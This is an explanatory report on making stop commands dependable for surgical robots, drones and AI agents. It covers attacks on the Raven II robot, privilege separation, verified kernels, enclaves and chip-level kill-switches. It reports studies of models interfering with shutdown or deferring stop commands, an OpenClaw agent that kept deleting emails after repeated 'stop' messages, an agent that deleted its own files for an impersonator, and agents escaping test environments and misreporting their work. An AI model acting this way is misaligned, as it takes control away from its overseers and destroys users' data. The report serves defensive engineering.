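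The Raven II's control software turns the surgeon's movements into motor commands and checks each command against fixed safety limits. It then sends the command to an interface board, which does not check whether the command has changed. The team's malicious software altered commands after the safety check and before they reached the board. It needed only a user account on the control computer, without administrator rights.

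The altered commands made the robot's arms jump a few millimetres within a few milliseconds. The robot went into emergency stop only after the arms had moved, and in a few cases the jump broke cables on the robot. If the instruments had been inside a patient, the jump could have torn tissue. In a second scenario, the malicious software changed the surgeon's instructions after the robot had received them, which could also cause jumps and unwanted halts.

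Authenticating the link from the console would not have prevented either attack, because the surgeon's messages arrived intact and the attacks made their changes afterward. Alemzadeh and colleagues considered adding encryption devices, but warned that these might slow the robot significantly and still leave a gap between the check and the movement.

The Raven II also had a separate small industrial controller that operates the brakes and halts the robot if heartbeats from the control software stop arriving. But the software withholds its heartbeat only when its own check finds an unsafe command. Commands altered after that check would not have stopped the heartbeats, so the controller would not have braked until the arm had already jumped. A separate stopping device adds little protection if it relies on the shared computer to report a problem.

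The study demonstrated harmful movements and false stops but did not test whether malicious software could cause a missed stop. The robot's physical emergency stop button acts on the industrial controller as well as on the software, so it might well have worked throughout. The argument that malicious software on a shared computer could cause missed stops is therefore based more on how operating systems work than on this experiment.

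### Predicting what a command will do

As a defence, the team built a detector that uses a mathematical model of the arm to predict the effect of each command before the motors receive it. It flags commands that would make the instrument jump more than 1 millimetre within 1 to 2 milliseconds, a limit based on advice from surgeons. The robot can then hold its last safe position or go into emergency stop.

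The calculation has to fit into a control loop that repeats every millisecond. The model therefore covers only the first three of the arm's seven joints, which largely determine the instrument's position. Each prediction averages about 0.011 milliseconds. The team set the detector's thresholds using 600 normal runs of the model. The detector raises an alarm only if motor acceleration, motor speed and joint speed all look abnormal.

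The team compared the detector with the robot's existing safety checks in simulated attacks:

| Attack | Method | Dangerous jumps detected | Harmless runs flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered surgeon's instructions (1,925 runs) | New detector | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| Altered surgeon's instructions (1,925 runs) | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| Altered motor commands (1,361 runs) | New detector | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |
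| Altered motor commands (1,361 runs) | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |

The paper reports an average accuracy of 90 per cent for the new detector, only slightly above the existing checks' average of almost 88. The improvement is much clearer in the detection rates. When the attack altered the surgeon's instructions, the existing checks missed nearly half of the dangerous jumps, while the new detector missed about a tenth. The new detector also aimed to catch jumps before the arm moved, whereas the existing checks reacted afterwards. The existing checks still caught 13 jumps that the new detector missed, so it makes sense to run both.

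The new detector also raised more false alarms. The published rates imply that about a fifth of the runs with altered instructions contained a dangerous jump, and that roughly a third of the detector's alarms in that test were false. If every alarm triggers an emergency stop, each false alarm would stop the robot mid-operation. But all of the runs simulated attacks, so they do not show how often the detector would interrupt ordinary surgery.

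The detector examines a command's effect, so it works even if the command came from software with a valid key. However, if the surgeon ordered a halt and the arm kept moving smoothly, the detector would not notice the missed stop because there would be no jump in the arm's motion.

The method is also hard to transfer to an AI agent. A sudden jump of more than a millimetre is almost always wrong in surgery, but deleting a file may be routine in one task and disastrous in another.

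Alemzadeh and colleagues recommended placing the detector as close to the motors as possible, so that an attacker would have to compromise hardware as well as the control software. The Raven II's interface board was the obvious place, but its simple 8-bit processor might not have been powerful enough for the calculations, so they suggested a separate trusted hardware module. A later article by Lin, Alemzadeh and colleagues, *Challenges and Opportunities in Detection of Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Attacks*, describes retrofitting the interface board to monitor every command before it reaches the motors.

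### Malicious software on the robot's internal network

Chung, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications*, studied the same robot but ran their malicious program on a separate computer that had joined the network connecting the robot's own programs. The original Robot Operating System did not authenticate these programs, so the malicious program could read their messages and take the place of a genuine program. The team worked in simulation to avoid damaging a real robot.

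The malicious program used the arm's movement data to estimate when an instrument was close to its target. In the simplest of three mock operations, the instrument was within 7.1 millimetres of the target at 99.9 per cent of the moments the program selected, compared with 80.3 per cent for the 2016 approach, which waited for the surgeon to press the foot pedal. The program then falsified data used to calculate the surgeon's touch feedback, and the simulated instrument went through a surface that the feedback should have helped the surgeon avoid. The team exaggerated one of the faults to make its effect visible, so the experiment is better evidence that such harm is possible than of how likely it is.

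As a defence, the team wrote a safety module that detects when one program displaces another. It then shuts down the program that publishes the robot's joint positions and can return the robot to a predefined safe position. The team expected few false alarms because such displacements are rare in normal use, but did not report a measured detection rate.

Message authentication would have been much more useful against the 2019 attack than in the 2016 study, where the malicious software was already inside the computer that received the messages. The security features of ROS 2, if configured properly, can stop an unknown program from joining the network. The robot's own safety checks also had a better chance against the 2019 attack, because the false data entered the system before any such checks rather than after them.

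The safety module works only if the intruder cannot tamper with it. Chung and colleagues trusted it because it ran with special privileges on the computer that coordinates the robot's programs. They were less confident about Secure ROS, an earlier security add-on, because an intruder able to change a single setting could turn it off.

These weaknesses extend beyond one ageing research robot. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, warns that compromised control software can alter a machine's physical behaviour. It recommends monitoring commands as the robot executes them and adding hardware safeguards that can block unsafe ones.

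### Four ways to arrange privileges

What authentication can guarantee for an AI agent depends on what the agent's software is allowed to do on the computer that handles the stop command. That software includes the harness and any code the model writes and runs.

| Arrangement | Does it reject forged stops? | Does it carry out genuine stops? |
|---|---|---|
| AI without system privileges, under its own account | Yes, while the separation between accounts holds | Usually, if the handler always has enough processor time and memory |
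| AI with the handler's privileges | Only if the AI's software leaves the key and the handler alone | Only if the AI's software does not interfere |
| AI with administrator rights | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Handler on separate hardware | Yes | Yes, if the handler controls something the AI needs and cannot bypass |

**AI without system privileges.** *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) recommends withholding system privileges from robot components that the owner does not fully trust. Each component should run as a different user, with the fewest privileges it needs and limits on processor time and memory.

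The limits matter because one program can disable another without having any rights over it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018) showed this on a small four-rotor drone in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*. They ran untrusted software in a container without special privileges, restricted it to one of the computer's four processor cores, and ran a simple safety controller outside the container. When a program in the container used the shared memory very heavily, the drone drifted and crashed. When they limited how fast each core could access memory, the drone wobbled briefly and then recovered.

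The experiment tested flight control rather than a stop command, but a command handler on a shared computer needs the same resources. If it cannot get them, a genuine stop may wait in a queue while the agent keeps working. Forged stops still fail, because overload doesn't make the handler accept invalid authentication tags.

An AI that runs with the stop handler's privileges is the closest match to the 2016 Raven II study, in which the attack needed only an ordinary user account. This setup is easy to create by accident. If a developer starts a coding agent from their own account, and the harness both handles the stop and runs the model's commands under that account, the operating system does not separate the handler from those commands. An outsider on the network who lacks the key still cannot forge a stop, but the AI's software may be able to read the key, and it could halt the work without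 sending a message.

A monitor running under a different account still helps here, because the AI's software cannot easily shut it down. The monitor can detect that the handler has stopped responding and halt the agent.

If the AI has administrator rights, its software can also change that monitor and the logs that would show what happened. Authentication may still work in ordinary use and reject every forged command from outsiders, but the operator has no technical guarantee that this will continue. People may grant these rights for reasons unrelated to stopping, such as letting an agent install software, and so weaken the stop command without noticing.

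If the handler runs on separate hardware, the AI's software can reach neither the key nor the program that checks it. NVIDIA's Sentry design takes a similar approach to monitoring. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it watches agents from a trust domain separate from the computer they run on. But the separate handler must also be able to enforce the stop, for example by cutting the power or network connection to the AI's computer. If it only passes a verified order back to that computer for the harness to carry out, the stop again depends on the shared machine.

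### Intruders, accidents and AI that acts against the stop

The AI's software might interfere with a stop command because an outsider has compromised it, because it makes a mistake, or because the AI itself acts against the stop. Any of these can cause a missed stop, but each calls for different precautions.

An outsider who compromises the AI's software gains whatever privileges it has, which is a strong reason to grant few. Outsiders can sometimes use those privileges without breaking in. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts a documented case in which an agent took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. Even careful tag checking by a command handler would not have prevented this, because the stranger acted through the agent.

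Outsiders can also choose when to attack, and both Raven II studies stress that the harm could look like an ordinary malfunction. Surgical robots sometimes move unexpectedly because of mechanical faults or human error, and this has injured patients, so an investigator might never look for an intruder.

Accidents probably deserve more attention than they get. An agent told to free up disk space might delete the handler's key file, or a runaway test might use all the memory. Moulard and colleagues rate threats to robots out of 15, based on factors such as potential damage and ease of exploitation. They give 15 to a user accidentally misconfiguring the robot and 14 to an attacker installing a malicious component. These scores are rough judgements, but they suggest that mistakes can be as great a threat as attacks.

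Fairly simple precautions work well against accidents, because nothing is trying to get around them. A separate account prevents the agent from deleting the key file, and a memory limit contains the runaway test. If the handler fails anyway, the loss of its heartbeat can reveal the failure before anyone needs to press stop. In another of the drone tests, Chen and colleagues shut down the main controller in flight. The monitor detected that commands from the main controller had stopped arriving and switched to the safety controller. Deliberate interference is harder to catch this way, since software with the handler's privileges might keep sending the heartbeat.

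The AI may also act against the stop itself, without any outsider involved. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports experiments in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism within their reach, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes similar behaviour by a language model controlling a robot dog, in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

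Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in one of these test environments. It attributes the behaviour to a misguided attempt to finish what the model treated as its main task, which is closer to a misunderstanding than to self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. In Palisade Research's simulated robot trials, however, explicit instructions to allow shutdown only made the behaviour less common.

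Whichever explanation is right, the stop still failed. Clear instructions take little effort and are worth giving, but the AI's software can still interfere with the stop. *The Law of Stop* therefore argues that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot "alter, disable, or circumvent". Of the four arrangements, only the separate account and the separate hardware can meet that standard, and the separate account meets it only while the operating system keeps the two accounts apart.

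## Moving the check out of the AI's reach

An ordinary operating system has many places where the separation between two user accounts can fail. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code, and a flaw in a privileged part of it can let a program in one account take over the whole computer. All of that code is part of the handler's trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold.

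Engineers can shrink that base until they can check it thoroughly, or move the handler onto hardware that does not run the AI's software.

### A kernel small enough to prove correct

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. A separation kernel does little more than divide one computer into partitions and block all contact between them, except through channels the designer has set up. Device drivers, file systems and network software run outside the kernel, where a flaw in one partition should not harm the others.

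seL4 is the best-known kernel that engineers can configure this way. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, with a computer-checked proof that the C code always behaves as specified. The proof covers every input, while testing can only cover a sample. It assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later proofs covered the compiled kernel on some processors, and showed that a program running on it cannot change data it has no right to change.

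In seL4, these rights are capabilities, tokens that programs cannot forge. To protect a stop command, a designer could put the handler and the AI's software in different partitions and give the handler a capability to suspend the AI's partition. The AI's software would have no capability over the handler. Even administrator rights would not let it interfere with the handler, because they would apply only to the copy of Linux inside its own partition.

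The US military research agency DARPA tested this kind of separation on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The test was part of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Klein, Andronick and colleagues give the developers' account in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). In 2013 a red team, professionals hired to attack the system, broke into the original version so thoroughly that they could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere.

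The engineers then rebuilt the software on the helicopter's mission computer around seL4 and put untrusted programs, such as the camera software, in their own partitions. The programme gave the red team access to one partition, but the team failed to reach the rest of the computer from there. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

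A failed break-in is often weak evidence of security because the attackers may have run out of time before finding a way in. Here they started inside the computer, where an AI agent's software would also start, so the result is more informative about protecting a command handler than a test from outside the network would be.

Several weaknesses remain. The kernel's proof does not cover the handler's own code, so a handler that misread timestamps would still reject genuine stops. A designer could also grant the wrong capabilities. Devices that write directly to memory can bypass the kernel unless separate hardware restricts them. Partitions also still compete for the processor and memory. A newer variant of seL4 can limit each one's processor time, but that would not have prevented the crash in Chen and colleagues' drone test, where the untrusted program overloaded the shared memory.

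A non-profit foundation has overseen seL4 since 2020, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has built a vehicle operating system on it. For an AI agent, the main obstacle is probably moving existing software to it, since harnesses and tools generally expect an ordinary operating system. The helicopter's engineers faced the same problem and started by running large parts of the old software unchanged inside partitions.

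### Enclaves on a shared processor

In a trusted execution environment, or enclave, the processor isolates a region of memory so that even the operating system cannot read it. Gloria Z (2026) assessed the technology in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

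Enclaves can also prove to someone far away which software they have loaded. This is called attestation, and it works in three steps:

1. As the software loads, the chip computes a hash of it.
2. The chip signs a report containing the hash and a nonce from the person checking, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. The signing key traces back to a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
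3. The person checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one they expected.

An operator could use this to check that a remote computer had loaded the right command handler, unaltered. However, a correct hash does not show that the handler is correct, or even that it is running, since, as Gloria Z points out, a program can be present without ever being executed. An audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security company Trail of Bits stressed that settings the hash does not cover can also change what the software does.

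The trusted computing base includes the chip's design, its firmware and the manufacturer's handling of keys. Anyone who obtained a chip's key could produce valid reports without having the chip. Researchers have also extracted secrets from enclaves many times. In one attack, software adjusted the processor's voltage to cause errors that leaked keys. Gloria Z does not think these attacks make enclaves useless, because complex systems always have bugs and manufacturers can patch many of them. Gloria Z regards the difficulty of auditing the hardware as the biggest problem.

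A more basic problem for a stop command is that server enclaves protect secrets and detect tampering but do not guarantee that the software inside them will run. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines on a server, still controls an enclave's access to memory, disks and devices. If the AI's software gained control of the hypervisor, it could keep every message from reaching the handler or give the handler no processor time. The stop would then fail even though the handler was intact and its attestation genuine.

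A harness outside the enclave can ignore a verified order that the enclave passes on, as it can with any separate handler. Moving the agent into the enclave too would not help, because the agent and the handler would again share a computer. The enclave should instead hold something that the agent needs and cannot get elsewhere. Gloria Z describes private AI services that should release the key to a model's weights only after checking the attestation. A handler could similarly hold the agent's credentials and issue short-lived ones only while it keeps receiving heartbeats from the operator. Blocking the heartbeats would then cut off the agent's access to outside services.

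This would cover only the copy of the agent that depends on that enclave. A hypervisor can start a second virtual machine without the safeguards, and the first machine's attestation will not reveal it.

#### An enclave on a robot's controller

Small processors make it easier to guarantee that the protected code runs. *Janus* (Longari, Jannone and colleagues) describes an attack detector for an industrial robot's low-level controller, the small computer that continually adjusts each motor's torque. The detector uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the chip into a "normal world" and a "secure world". Ordinary control code runs in the normal world and cannot read or change anything in the secure one.

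A timer in the secure world interrupts the control code at regular intervals, and the normal world cannot switch the timer off. The detector then compares the arm's motion with a mathematical model of how it should move. If the difference is too large, it stops the motors and keeps the processor halted until someone restarts it. The detector does not depend on the control code to pass on a stop, because the control code cannot run while the secure world holds the processor.

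The team tested the detector on a simulated arm with two joints, using four movements based on tasks such as cutting and painting. It caught most sudden disturbances within a few tenths of a second, often before the arm had strayed more than a few millimetres. It was much worse at detecting slow drift, raising an alarm in only 10 of 24 cases, which covered two drift attacks, four movements and three ways of filtering the signal. In one missed case, the arm ended up 28 centimetres off course. The detector raised no false alarms in normal operation, but the team had chosen its thresholds to avoid them.

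On a physical development board, each check took 1.408 milliseconds. Switching between the two worlds took only 0.012 milliseconds of that, so the isolation itself adds almost no time. The whole check would still be too slow to run in every one-millisecond cycle of a robot like the Raven II. Longari and colleagues suggest running it every few cycles on slower hardware, which delays detection.

Janus does not authenticate commands. It trusts the sensors, the motors and the high-level controller, which directs the arm's movement. If the high-level controller ignored an operator's stop command and continued the planned movement, the arm would still be following its reference, so the detector would not halt it. A stop handler could, however, use the same timer to check at each interval whether a valid heartbeat had arrived, and halt the processor if none had.

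### Circuits and processors outside the computer

The oldest way to keep a stop out of software's reach is to use a separate circuit. A factory robot's emergency stop button typically opens a circuit that passes through a safety relay. The circuit has two channels, so one stuck contact does not disable the stop, and a broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button. Many motor drives also have a safe torque off function, which blocks the signals that make the motor turn while leaving the drive's electronics powered. An arm holding a heavy load also needs a brake, because a motor without torque cannot hold the load up.

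A wired button has no message to forge and needs no key, but someone has to be close enough to press it. Stopping the machine from a distance requires a receiver connected to the circuit, and that receiver becomes the command handler. On the cranes that Andersson and colleagues tested, the safety relays worked, but the radio messages that controlled them were vulnerable.

A better receiver would be a small dedicated controller that checks the tag and freshness value on each message and opens the relay when a stop command arrives or the heartbeats cease. The people relying on it would need to trust its firmware, its keys and the relay. Even if messages to the controller had to pass through the AI's computer, blocking them would only halt the machine. The controller must determine when to open the relay independently of the AI's computer, unlike the Raven II's controller, which waited for the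 compromised computer to report a problem.

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents are switches that cut a server's power or network connection. But cutting the power also stops other customers' work on that server, and cutting the network connection leaves local programs running.

#### NVIDIA's Sentry

The chipmaker NVIDIA has a more selective design. In *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, NVIDIA (2026) says it chose this design because several leading AI laboratories had reported that agents broke out of their test environments, and some agents misreported what they had done. The company compares its approach to that of web browsers, which became safer when they stopped trusting the code in web pages.

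The design has two layers. OpenShell, an open-source program, runs each agent in a sandbox on the server's main processor and enforces rules on what the agent can do. Sentry runs on a different processor, the BlueField-4, which handles the server's network traffic. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) explains that the BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the AI model, between the agent's harness and tools and the model, so every request for the model's next output has to pass through it.

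From that position, Sentry inspects traffic in both directions through a gateway called DOCA Tower, which compares each request with the access rules. A second component, DOCA Argus, examines the memory of the agent's environment from outside, so Sentry can check, without relying on the agent, whether the expected software is running. According to NVIDIA, Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds and keeps tamper-evident records on the separate processor.

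NVIDIA presents Sentry as a way to enforce policies, but a stop command could be handled in the same place. A handler on the BlueField-4 could verify an operator's order to stop session 41 and then refuse that session's requests to the model. The agent's loop could not start another round, and other sessions could continue. According to NVIDIA, services on the same type of processor can also enforce rules on file access, so a stop could cut off access to networked storage as well.

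Refusing further model output would not end a script the agent had already started on the main processor. An operator would still have to kill the script through OpenShell or the operating system, or cut the server's power.

The trusted computing base is also far larger than a relay's. DOCA Tower is based on Envoy, a widely used open-source program for routing network traffic, and it must process whatever the agent sends. The agent might therefore be able to exploit a flaw in that program, even though the processor is separate. Sentry also uses AI models to classify agents' communications, and these could raise false alarms. An operator's signed stop command should not have to wait for that classification.

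### Petrie's off-switch inside the AI chip

Power switches and network processors work only where someone trustworthy controls the building. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, considers chips that thieves or smugglers have taken to an unknown place. Such a chip may be shielded and offline, so nobody can reliably send it an order to stop. Petrie therefore proposes a chip that needs regular permission to keep working.

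Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block performs some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as directing data left or right, and works only while it has a positive usage allowance. It gets permission as follows:

1. The block generates a 128-bit random nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key.
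3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit, then adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Every operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working.

The nonce prevents anyone from using a licence twice. Petrie estimates that the blocks might use 36 trillion licences over five years, in which case the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence is about

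36 × 10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵.

The inputs listed for this estimate (a million chips, 1,000 blocks on each and two licences a day) actually give about 3.6 trillion licences, but a tenfold discrepancy doesn't matter in practice for a number this small.

The blocks hold only a public key, so someone who stole a block could not use it to sign licences. The software that carries nonces and licences to and from the blocks does not need to be trustworthy. An AI that controlled this software could withhold licences and so halt the chip, but it could not create a licence to extend its own permission.

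#### Why so many blocks

Petrie's design is meant to reverse the usual situation, in which a defender has to prevent every attack while an attacker needs only one to succeed. Disabling a single block would gain an attacker almost nothing, because the others would still halt the chip. Physically altering thousands of tiny circuits without damaging the logic beside them would be extremely difficult.

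The blocks take up little space on a chip. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip.

Identical blocks could share a flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs. Some could use a stored counter instead of a random number, in case the random number generator is faulty. Others could use secret keys, in case quantum computers break the signature scheme. One type uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. About 100 licences over five years would expose at most half of the bits. Someone who had recorded every licence would still have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which would take roughly a year at one attempt per second.

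This redundancy is meant to stop people who have laboratories. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. An AI running as software in a well-guarded data centre cannot cut into a chip, so a single block might be enough to stop it. But the voltage attack on enclaves showed that software can sometimes cause physical faults, which is a reason for some caution. Many blocks would help there too, because the same fault would have to defeat thousands of them.

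The authoriser's private key is a weak point that adding more blocks cannot fix. Anyone who stole it could license chips indefinitely, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign a licence together.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares these scattered blocks with a proposal for one "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, which would monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. The enclosed processor is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has established how much it would slow the chip. Ansari also considers adapting the performance counters that chips already have. This would be the cheapest option but also the weakest,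 because software can reach those counters through the firmware.

On-chip mechanisms like these are some way off. Ansari cites one review that found no functional prototypes. Another estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and then about 4 more years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. The chips already in data centres would have no such switch.

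### A chip that obeys a signed order

Forzani (2026) takes the opposite approach in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis. The chip runs normally until it receives an authenticated order, which Forzani calls a trigger, and then disables or slows its own computing.

The 64-byte trigger uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard method that encrypts a message and adds an authentication tag. A small module on the chip reads triggers from data on its way to memory, checks the tag with a stored secret key, and uses a counter to reject replays. The module has no software interface, and neither the operating system nor the AI model can detect it operating.

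A trusted monitor outside the chip sends the trigger, so an operator's stop command would have to go through that monitor. The monitor and its copy of the key then become part of the trusted computing base.

Forzani wrote the module in code that specifies circuits and tested it with two small graphics processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module accepted valid triggers and rejected replays in both. This is good evidence that the logic works, but nobody has manufactured the chip, and commercial AI chips are far more complicated than either design.

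Checking a trigger takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds on a chip running at one gigahertz. A message normally takes far longer than that to cross a network. The cryptographic circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a graphics processor's area.

Keys are more of a concern because the chip stores a secret that can also be used to create triggers. As with Unitree's robots, a key shared by every chip would be only as safe as the least protected chip. Petrie recommends giving each circuit its own secret where a design has to store one. The chip must also keep its counter value when it loses power.

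Forzani's tests also covered "toggle semantics". If this means that each valid trigger switches the chip to the opposite state, it is risky for a stop command. An operator unsure whether the first stop had arrived might send another with a new counter and switch the chip back on. Separate stop and resume commands would avoid this.

### Halting on an order or when permission lapses

The two chip designs fail in nearly opposite ways.

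| Situation | Chip halts when ordered (Forzani) | Chip halts when permission lapses (Petrie) |
|---|---|---|
| Link works | Halts microseconds after the order reaches it | Halts when its remaining allowance runs out |
| Someone blocks the link | Keeps running: missed stop | Eventually halts, even if nobody wanted it to |
| Thief obtains the key | Can halt chips | Can keep chips running |
| Owner loses every copy of the key | Nobody can halt the chip this way | Nobody can renew its permission |

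If the main worry is an AI whose software might block a stop command, permission that expires unless renewed is the safer choice, for the same reason that heartbeats protect a robot against jamming. But Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that they survive network failures, and an unwanted AI could keep running until its licence expired. Deochake's heartbeat credentials, by comparison, cut off sub-agents within about 40 seconds.

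The delay could also be longer than a licence's nominal length, because the allowance is measured in operations instead of hours. A licence meant to cover one day at full speed would last two days on a chip running at half speed. Shorter licences involve the same trade-off as shorter heartbeat timeouts, and the authoriser would also have to answer every chip's requests more often.

Someone who controls the data centre can avoid the delay by briefly cutting the power. Every block's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so the chip would not work again until the authoriser issued new licences. Stolen chips could keep working until their allowance ran out, because nobody trustworthy can reach their power supply.

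A chip could include both mechanisms, with a signed order to stop it quickly and expiring permission in case the order never arrives. Neither would let an operator stop just one agent. A provider runs many customers' requests on the same chip and may send an agent's next request to a different one, so halting a single chip could interrupt other customers while the agent continues on another chip. To stop only session 41, it would be better to refuse its requests before they reach the model.

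## When the AI model itself reads the stop command

Refusing session 41's requests halts the agent regardless of what the model would have output next. Many AI agents have no such control. The operator types "stop" into a chat, the harness adds the message to the model's input, and the agent halts only if the model's next output causes the harness to stop it.

A motor controller cuts the power when it receives a valid stop command, even if the arm is one movement away from finishing. A language model computes its output from everything in its input, so its response to a stop command can also depend on the task, the developer's instructions and the contents of any file the agent has opened.

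### Text has no proof of origin

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through messaging apps, works this way. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a program called the gateway runs on the user's computer and receives messages from services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. It combines each message with the chat history, the agent's skills and its permitted tools, then calls the model. The default agent can run programs on the same computer.

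The model receives a stop command as one passage in a long text. The harness labels each passage by source, for example as the user's message or a tool's output, and developers train models to give these sources different weight. But a label shows only how the text reached the model. If an agent reads a stop command in a spreadsheet, the label "tool output" does not show who wrote the command.

Adding a digital signature to the message would not help by itself, because the model needs a program to check it.

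### Typed stops that did not stop the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. In Yue's account, which Willison (2026) quotes, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software running the model shortens a long conversation history, and the agent lost her instruction to wait.

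The agent began deleting. Yue's screenshots show her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then typing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over the next three minutes. It kept issuing commands, one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

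Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

Message authentication would have made no difference. The stop commands came from the agent's owner, and nothing suggests that the agent failed to recognize them as the owner's. The published accounts do not establish why the stop commands failed. The model may have received them and continued anyway, or the harness may have delayed them until a run of other commands had finished. A better model would fix only the first problem. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on the model.

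The compaction also shows that an agent can lose any order that exists only as text in its history. If the agent's only record of a stop is a line in its chat history, a later compaction could remove it, whereas a robot that follows RCAN's rules stays halted until someone clears the stop.

### A shutdown for a stranger

The opposite failure happened in the same month, when the agent mentioned earlier shut down for a stranger. *Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which researchers tried to mislead AI agents they had connected to the chat service Discord. One researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for private information, and Ash told the researcher to go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again.

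The trick failed in the same channel because Discord gives each account a permanent user ID, and Ash noticed that the ID had not changed along with the name. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation. This time Ash accepted the name as proof of identity and obeyed, even deleting the files that held its memory and settings.

Ash rejected several researchers' attempts to impersonate its owner before one succeeded. But its check depended on what happened to be in its history. The researchers suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would let Ash check identity in new channels, but only on Discord. Having the harness compare the IDs would be safer still, because ordinary code returns the same result in every channel.

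Another case from the same study shows that a model may agree to stop and still keep running. Under pressure from a person whose privacy it had violated, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It then answered the next person who wrote to it, because it had no way to block messages or halt its own processing.

### A signature the model can check

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested what models do when they can find out whether a stop command is genuine. Each test has three steps:

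1. The team takes a recording of an agent at work, with its messages and the results of its commands.
2. They cut the recording at a chosen point and insert a stop command.
3. They give this shortened history to a model and record how it responds.

For each stop, a controller outside the agent's task interface creates a new Ed25519 key pair. It signs the wording of the stop, the task's identifier and the time, then discards the private key. The model's instructions already contain a short fingerprint of the public key, which identifies the trusted operator.

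The model can answer with one of four commands: TERMINATE, DEFER, REJECT or VALIDATE. If it chooses VALIDATE, the controller runs the cryptographic check and returns a line beginning "VERIFIED key". The check is optional and doesn't halt anything, so the model must still choose one of the other three commands. The result reaches the model as text too, so the model relies on the harness to prevent other text from being mistaken for a result.

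The team tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three datasets. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 of tasks on a computer's command line, and SWE-chat of recorded sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. The stop came in six versions: a plain request, an order from a human overseer, an urgent production failure, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the token budget was nearly used up. With 10 insertion points for each, that makes

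7 × 3 × 50 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 tests.

The models deferred or rejected the stop command, or tried to carry on with the task, in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. These rates are high for a stop command, although they would be low for a chatbot's mistakes. An emergency stop button that failed as often as the models did on Terminal-Bench, about once in 28 presses, would not be fit for use.

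### Why some models carried on

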